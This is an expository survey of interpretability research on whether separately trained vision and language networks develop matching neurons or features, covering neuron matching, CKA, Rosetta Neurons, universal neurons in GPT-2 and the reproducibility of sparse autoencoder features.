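For conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the prediction models had trained badly. Their results give some support to the second possibility, because adding a mild penalty lowered the error in every layer, so the models without one had either overfitted or not finished training.

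Li and colleagues related these results to the old dispute about local and distributed codes. A neuron that matches a single neuron in another network suggests a local code. If predicting a neuron had required the other network's whole layer, the code would be fully distributed, and individual neurons would be interchangeable with other directions in the layer's activation space. Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers mix a local code with a "slightly distributed" one, in which a few neurons together cover the same features in both networks but divide them up differently.

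### A stricter test finds almost no matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate techniques with one definition of a match. They described each neuron by the list z of its activations on many inputs. A group of neurons in one network matches a group in another if every neuron in either group is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in the other group:

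distance(z, nearest weighted sum) ≤ ε × length(z),

where ε sets the tolerance. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with both complete layers and removes every neuron that fails the test. It then repeats the test, because removing some neurons can make others fail. The similarity of the two layers is the share of neurons left at the end.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the similarity was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, but Wang and colleagues thought this had little to do with learning the same intermediate features. Layers near the input receive the same pictures and have few weights per neuron, while layers near the output must agree if both networks are accurate.

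Wang and colleagues also looked for matching groups of neurons that cannot be divided into smaller matches. If two networks had the same neurons, many of these groups would contain one neuron from each network. They found very few small groups, even in layers that were similar overall.

This seems to contradict the close pairs that Li and colleagues found, but the new test was much stricter. For one neuron to match another, the cosine similarity between their lists of activations must be at least

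√(1 − ε²).

With ε = 0.5, the similarity threshold is 0.87, so a pair with a similarity of 0.8 fails. One failure can also lead to others. If five neurons in one network predict a neuron in the other, and the algorithm removes two of the five, the predicted neuron may fail too. The near-zero scores therefore show that the layers are not close copies of each other, but the layers could still have a good deal in common. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that either the networks had learned completely different representations or the test was a poor measure of similarity.

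### Why the similarity of whole layers does not settle the question

Other researchers compared whole layers instead of pairing neurons. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that an early method, SVCCA, aligns two layers through linear transformations because their neurons have no natural correspondence. SVCCA can therefore find two layers similar even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

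Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity measure that allows every invertible linear transformation cannot give a meaningful answer when a layer has more neurons than there are pictures in the test. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 pictures, for example, there are enough adjustable weights to fit almost any set of activations to any other.

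They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. If X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with a row for each picture, a column for each neuron and every column's mean subtracted, the simplest version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA reliably identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, which the older measures did not.

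But rotating a layer does not change its CKA with another layer. If the second layer is a rotated copy of the first, then Y = XQ. Rotation does not change the sum of squares, so ‖XᵀY‖, ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are all equal and CKA is 1. If the first layer has 256 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and the rotation is random, a typical correlation between a neuron in the first layer and one in the second is about 0.06, and even a neuron's best match usually has a correlation below 0.2. CKA can therefore be 1 when hardly any neuron has a counterpart.

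A low CKA score also would not rule out shared neurons. Neurons with large activations dominate the score, so two layers could share a set of weakly active neurons without scoring much higher.

The same limitation applies to much of the evidence that vision networks converge. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a finding that networks trained with and without labels have very similar intermediate layers but different final ones. This suggests that the intermediate layers contain similar information, but it doesn't show whether the networks divide that information among neurons in the same way.

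Some newer measures do depend on the individual neurons, including the one introduced in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). A review by Yamins and Nayebi cites a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues as showing that scores on such measures are meaningfully above chance. Early layers in one network also tend to match early layers in another, and late layers tend to match late ones. But scores can be above chance even if most neurons have no close counterpart.

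### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues, who think that features recur, pointed out another weakness of correlation as evidence. A fur detector in one network could correlate strongly with a dog detector in another. Someone who doubts that neurons are meaningful could therefore accept every correlation Li and colleagues reported and still deny that the networks had learned the same features.

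Olah and colleagues thought researchers should establish what a neuron detects in one network, then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in others. They also thought researchers should check that corresponding features connect to one another through the same pattern of weights in each network.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) proposed that similar features form in different vision networks, but its evidence fell well short of establishing this. It showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (neurons that fire where fine detail meets smooth texture) in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported a couple of such low-level features in networks trained to classify scenes instead of objects. The paper called this evidence "anecdotal" and said it was unclear whether these features were the rule or the exception.

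*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives examples of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each is a single neuron, not a combination of neurons chosen to imitate a detector in InceptionV1. In each network, the detectors together cover all angles, although the particular angles vary between networks.

The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The agreement is less precise for AlexNet, which has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

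The weights provide more convincing evidence. Schubert and colleagues applied the factorisation they had used on InceptionV1 to AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and in each network found the same two groups of inputs, one for high frequencies and one for low. There would be no particular reason to expect these inputs in a neuron that merely correlated with frequency changes. This is close to the test that Olah and colleagues had asked for, but it covers only one simple feature in an early layer. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, Schubert and colleagues found only three candidate detectors.

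### Rosetta Neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues searched eight vision models for recurring neurons without choosing a feature in advance. The models differed far more from one another than the four AlexNets did. Some learned from class labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and three were image generators.

The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and ran these through the other models. They then correlated each generator channel's activation maps with those of every channel, at any layer, in each other model. They kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five closest matches. They called a generator channel a Rosetta Neuron if it had a partner in every other model, and merged near-duplicates into a single concept.

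This typically produced about 50 concepts. The concepts for pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, included the fish, a person's head and hand, a shirt, skin tone, shading and the outlines of objects. The method didn't rely on a list of labels, so it could find concepts such as shading that Network Dissection would miss.

Dravid and colleagues compiled these lists one class at a time, so each match is based on a narrower range of pictures. Two neurons that both respond to hands in pictures of tench may respond differently to other pictures, just as neurons in BERT responded to different patterns when researchers switched to a different text collection. The rule for keeping a pair also sets no minimum correlation, so any two networks will have at least one pair that passes, the most correlated one.

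They also used the matched neurons to guide image generation, which gives evidence beyond correlation. They recorded the activation maps of Rosetta Neurons in a classifier or similar model as it processed a real photograph, then adjusted a generator's input until its own Rosetta Neurons produced the same maps. With a photograph of a dog, a generator that could only make cats produced a cat in the same pose. The matched neurons must carry corresponding information about where features such as noses and ears are.

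The researchers could also generate images for a single matched pair, starting from several random inputs. One pair that seemed to respond to a hat turned out to respond to the colour red, because the generated images shared the colour but not the hat. This helps with the problem of the fur and dog detectors, although the researchers showed only a few examples and did not test every pair.

Adding the matched neurons also improved the generator's reconstructions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A standard measure of pixel accuracy rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which is equivalent to roughly 28% less squared error. The baseline method used no matched neurons, so any extra guidance about the picture's layout might have produced part of the gain.

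### How similar are untrained networks?

Testing whether training makes neurons converge requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones. Brown and colleagues did this with ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They found the best one-to-one pairing between two networks' neurons and averaged how well the pairs matched. This average barely changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, it was higher for two networks with random weights than for two trained ones, so by this measure training makes neurons less alike.

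Dravid and a partly different team reached the opposite result in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared image generators with three families of other vision models, using 50,000 generated pictures and counting only pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of such pairs grew steadily with size in trained networks. Untrained networks had few, and larger ones did not consistently have more.

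The two measures may capture different things. If most neurons in an untrained network roughly follow the brightness of the picture, the average correlation between two such networks will be high. But no neuron will have a partner that stands out, so few pairs will be each other's closest match. Training could then reduce the overall correlation while creating a smaller number of distinctive pairs.

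Brown and colleagues also tested whether differences in early layers cause differences in later ones. They copied the first two blocks of layers from a trained network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. The later neurons then matched those of the original network significantly better, in both a convolutional network and a transformer. Small differences in early features may therefore lead to larger differences in the features built from them. This would fit the decline that Li and colleagues saw from conv1 to conv4, but not the partial recovery in conv5.

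### A growing number but a shrinking share

For trained models, Dravid and colleagues found that the number of recurring neurons follows a power law,

R = c Nᵅ,

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant, and the exponent α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their vision models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 600,000, a 15-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of recurring neurons would grow about fivefold over that range, so their share of the total would fall to about a third of what it was.

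Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model based on superposition. They rank features by importance, and assume that the importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for keeping features separate from one another in single neurons. Separating a feature that is badly mixed helps a lot, while making a clean feature cleaner helps less. The best way to spend the budget gives the feature with rank r a separation of

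s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The total cost grows in proportion to r₀^β. Setting this equal to the budget gives

r₀ ∝ N^(1/β).

Since β is greater than 1, the number of well-separated features grows more slowly than the network. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.67.

In this model, a neuron recurs across networks if one feature dominates it. Other neurons mix many less important features, and each network mixes them differently. The model therefore implies that most mixed neurons, such as those Li and colleagues mentioned that respond to both wheels and faces, appear in only one network.

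Dravid and colleagues tested this by using their AI judge to assess neurons' top pictures. In larger models, the judge found a single meaning in a larger share of the recurring neurons and a smaller share of the others. This fits the prediction, but top pictures can make a neuron look more selective than it is. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the judge applied the same test to both.

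The assumptions about importance and budget are also simplifications that the researchers have not derived from how networks train. The count does not cover everything that networks share. If two networks each spread the same feature over three neurons, but in different ways, a search for matching pairs can miss it.

### A similar detector in mice

Hubel and Wiesel found cells in cats that respond to edges long before anyone saw edge filters in trained networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks revealed a feature unknown to biologists, who then found it in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

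Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to make 20 pictures for each neuron, as different from one another as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the response to the neuron's best picture. When they showed these pictures to the same mice, the real neurons responded on average at 75% of the response to their best picture.

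For many neurons, the pictures had two distinct parts, one that could contain any section of a particular texture and one that always contained the same pattern. The texture part had the higher spatial frequency in about 77% of the neurons tested.

Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with striped patterns. According to their model, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to a picture containing the boundary between bird and background. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells preferred a single striped pattern with no boundary.

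The researchers did not start from a list of features to look for, so they are unlikely to have found this one because they expected it. However, they tested the striped patterns only on the predictive model. That model is itself a convolutional network trained on photographs, so it might respond to artificial patterns in ways that mouse neurons do not.

Ding and colleagues say that the mouse neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. However, in the mouse neurons, the low-frequency side requires a specific pattern and matters less than the textured, high-frequency side, whereas the two sides matter about equally in InceptionV1. The mouse neurons kept 74% of their response when the researchers blanked out the low-frequency side of the image that most excited each one, but only 33% when they blanked out the high-frequency side.

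## Do separately trained language models develop the same neurons?

Researchers who studied neurons in language models usually started from a property, such as quotation marks or sentiment, and looked for a neuron that tracked it. Comparing separately trained models is another way to choose which neurons to study. Each training run starts from different random weights, so a neuron that arose by chance in one run should have no counterpart in the next. A neuron that recurs across runs probably helps with the task. Other researchers found the sentiment neuron again when they retrained the network, but they were already looking for it.

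### Ranking the neurons of translation networks

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) searched for recurring neurons without first choosing a property to look for. They trained 18 LSTM networks of the same design on United Nations documents. Five groups of three translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, one language per group, and a sixth group of three only copied English. The three networks in each group trained on different sets of 500,000 sentences.

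The researchers compared the 500 neurons in the top layer of each network's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They ranked them in four ways:

- **MaxCorr** is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in any other network.
- **MinCorr** takes the neuron's best match in each of the other networks, then uses the weakest of these matches.
- **Regression** measures how well a weighted sum of all the neurons in another network predicts the neuron.
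- **SVCCA** ranks directions instead of neurons, by how strongly they correlate with directions in another network.

If a neuron's best matches in three other networks have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.2. MinCorr is therefore high only when a neuron has a close match in every network. Both measures use the absolute value of the correlation.

To test whether highly ranked neurons matter, Anthony Bau and colleagues ran the encoder, set some of its neurons to zero for every word, and used the rest of the network to produce the translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

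| Removed from an English-Spanish network | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|
| 50 highest-ranked neurons | 15–20 points |
| 50 lowest-ranked neurons | 2–3 points |
| 5 highest-ranked SVCCA directions | 15 points |

The three neuron rankings gave similar results, and removing the top neurons also did more damage in the other language pairs. Removing five directions did about as much damage as removing 50 neurons, an early sign that what the networks shared did not correspond exactly to single neurons.

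### Position, punctuation and tense

Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. In one English-Spanish network, position explained more than 60% of the variation in eight of the ten neurons with the highest MinCorr, and the identity of the current word explained over 90% in the other two. The top SVCCA directions mostly tracked word identity. Anthony Bau and colleagues suggested that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, while information about a word is spread over many.

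They also found a neuron for text inside brackets or quotation marks in 13 of the 15 translation networks. In these networks, the best neuron had an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.76 and was among the top 37 of 500 by MaxCorr, while the second-best never scored above 0.44. In the other two networks, no neuron scored above 0.38, and the best one ranked below 100th by MaxCorr.

Verb tense gave the clearest evidence that the task determines which neurons recur. A tense neuron in one English-Arabic network had counterparts in the other two, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. Its best match in a French network had a correlation of 0.69 in magnitude. The best matches were weaker in a Chinese network (0.51) and in a network that only copied English (0.33). Chinese verbs do not mark tense, and a network can copy a verb without working out its tense.

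### Changing the translation

Anthony Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing these kinds of neuron. For each property, such as tense, they used labelled sentences to find the encoder neurons that best predicted it in the translation. To change a verb from past to present tense, they set the neuron's activation at that verb to a value calculated from its average activations for the two tenses.

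| Change in an English-Spanish network | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Most failed attempts to change tense left a verb that no longer matched any word with a tense. This happened to 311 of 1,225 past-tense verbs, while only 85 stayed in the past. The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about two points, but pushing a neuron too far produced nonsense. Raising the value of one number neuron first changed the Spanish for "the interested parties" to "the interested party" and eventually to "Gran útil" ("great useful").

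This experiment shows that a single neuron can influence tense. It is weaker evidence that recurring neurons are special, because the researchers chose the neurons using labels rather than their correlation with other networks.

### Choosing neurons with and without labels

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), several of whom had also worked on the first study, directly compared the two ways of choosing neurons in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. Their cross-model method is essentially MaxCorr, applied to three networks per language pair with the same design but different training data and starting weights. Removing the 50 top-ranked neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 0.5. LSTM language models showed the same pattern.

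The correlation ranking might only have separated active neurons from idle ones, since a neuron whose value hardly changes is unlikely to correlate with anything or affect the translation. To check this, Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by variance. The top 50 neurons in the two rankings overlapped by less than 10%, and removing neurons in order of variance damaged translation less than removing them in order of correlation.

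Their supervised method starts from a labelled property, such as part of speech. It trains a linear classifier on the activations by minimising

prediction error + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²,

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The first penalty is the L1 penalty from the sentiment neuron study, and the second keeps groups of correlated neurons together. The neurons with the largest weights are the most useful for predicting the property. They are not necessarily the most useful for translating, and removing them hurt translation less than removing the top cross-model neurons did. The cross-model method needs no labels, but it requires several trained networks and leaves someone to work out what each neuron does.

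The cross-model neurons again often responded to position, as well as to conjunctions, determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation. The position neurons may also exaggerate the effect of ablation. One that Dalvi and colleagues illustrate is negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and positive at the end. Setting it to zero therefore falsely marks every word as being in the middle of a sentence, instead of just removing the information about position.

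This evidence for recurring neurons is narrower than the evidence from vision. The many translation networks all had one design, while high-low frequency detectors and Rosetta Neurons appeared in several architectures. Researchers had also traced the vision detectors through their weights, but nobody did the same for the position or bracket neurons. However, the language researchers tested whether recurring neurons mattered by removing them, which Li and colleagues had not done with their four AlexNets.

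### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran a much larger search in transformers. They used five versions of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, with only the random seed differing within each size, and ran some of the same tests on Pythia-160M. They recorded the activations of each model's MLP neurons on 100 million tokens of text, then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others.

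With so many candidates, a neuron's best match will look fairly good by chance. They therefore subtracted the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons:

excess(i) = average over models of [ max r(i, neuron) − max r(i, random mixture) ].

Excess correlation combines the correlation method with the rotation test used on AlexNet. A neuron scores highly only if it resembles a neuron in other models more than it resembles arbitrary directions in those models. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that this threshold has no principled basis.

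| Model | MLP neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons. But GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, and their shares differ more than threefold, so size cannot be the only cause.

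The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. The researchers wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a label explained.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, words that begin with it | – |
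| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or kind of text, such as medical writing or places in Canada | – |

Unigram neurons were the most common type. Many neurons again responded to position or word identity, but some responded to meaning. The tests probably undercount the neurons that respond to meaning, because a test for a topic is much harder to write than a test for a comma.

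Training may also produce common, simple features most consistently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models' predictions converge faster and more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. The study measured the models' outputs, so it only suggests an explanation for the neurons.

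Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each responds to one rare feature. The activations of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which is what a mixture of many features would produce. Both patterns fit the later finding in vision models that neurons with a single meaning recur more often than neurons with several.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that some neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, while others lower it. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that promote tokens became more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that suppress them predominated in the last layers. Models can therefore distribute these types of neurons across layers in a similar way even if few of their individual neurons match.

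They concluded that neurons are not the right unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. The low share of universal neurons supports this but does not prove it, because a neuron that appears in only one model may still be essential to that model.

### Do universal neurons do most of the work?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. With the same threshold of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three-quarters. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

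Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas setting all the other neurons to zero changed them very little. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-2 Small can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, a surprising result that needs replication before anyone relies on it. Much of the change came from universal neurons in the first layer, so the result may have more to do with that layer than with universal neurons in general.

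### Directions recur more reliably than neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied features, the directions found by sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons. These features reappeared in different models, and they took this as a sign that features are more than a convenient description of one model. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how much better features match across models than neurons do. They compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that has no attention and, like an LSTM, updates an internal state as it reads. For each Pythia neuron, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba neuron, and they did the same for features.

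| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Neurons in Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 |
| Features in Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features in two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Features from two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, while fewer than 15% of its neurons had a match above 0.4. The features' much larger pool of candidate matches explains little of this gap, because random autoencoders of the same size and sparsity averaged below 0.2.

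The comparison is somewhat biased against neurons, since Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons. But few neurons matched even in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, where the models had identical architectures. Directions therefore recur more reliably than single neurons, at least in models of this size.

Simple features also reach high correlations more easily. For example, one closely matched pair responded to the phrase "more or less". Wang and colleagues noticed that complex features could have similar meanings in the two models but still correlate weakly.

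### How reproducible are the features themselves?

An autoencoder trained twice on the same model does not always find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. They concluded that autoencoders usefully divide up a model's activations rather than provide a complete list of the features it uses.

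Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the average correlation of 0.806 above. Paulo and Belrose compared weights instead of activations, and two features with different weights can fire on much the same text. They also mostly used TopK autoencoders, which they found to be less stable than the standard type used by Wang and colleagues.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser test that used only outgoing weights, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

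Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, because those fire less often. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features.

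The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues inferred that each autoencoder learns different axes within a shared region.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern across different models. They paired autoencoder features from Pythia, Gemma and Llama models by correlation, then compared how the features were arranged relative to one another. The arrangements were much more alike than with random pairings. However, they dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing and kept only pairs whose top tokens had a word in common, which raised the scores. The result therefore applies only to the features that matched well.

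### One set of features for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on four models at once: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own weights into and out of a shared list of features. The shared autoencoder explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features that were learned by separate autoencoders and matched after training.

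The autoencoder's training imposed part of this agreement. At every step, it used the same features for all four models on a piece of text, and it trained the autoencoder to reconstruct one model's activations from another's. A fairer test is to select features separately for each model. When each model's 128 strongest features for a token were selected this way, about 59 on average were common to all four.

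Ognev and colleagues also froze the list and attached models that had not been used to create it. They trained only each new model's own weights, and the reconstructions were nearly as good as those of an autoencoder made for that model. This was true even for Qwen3.5, where most layers use a different form of attention.

Features with the same meaning did not always have the same effect in different models. When the researchers scored how strongly each labelled feature affected a model's output, the scores for different models had an average correlation of only 0.48. A label written for one model may therefore describe when a feature fires in another model, but not how it affects that model's output.
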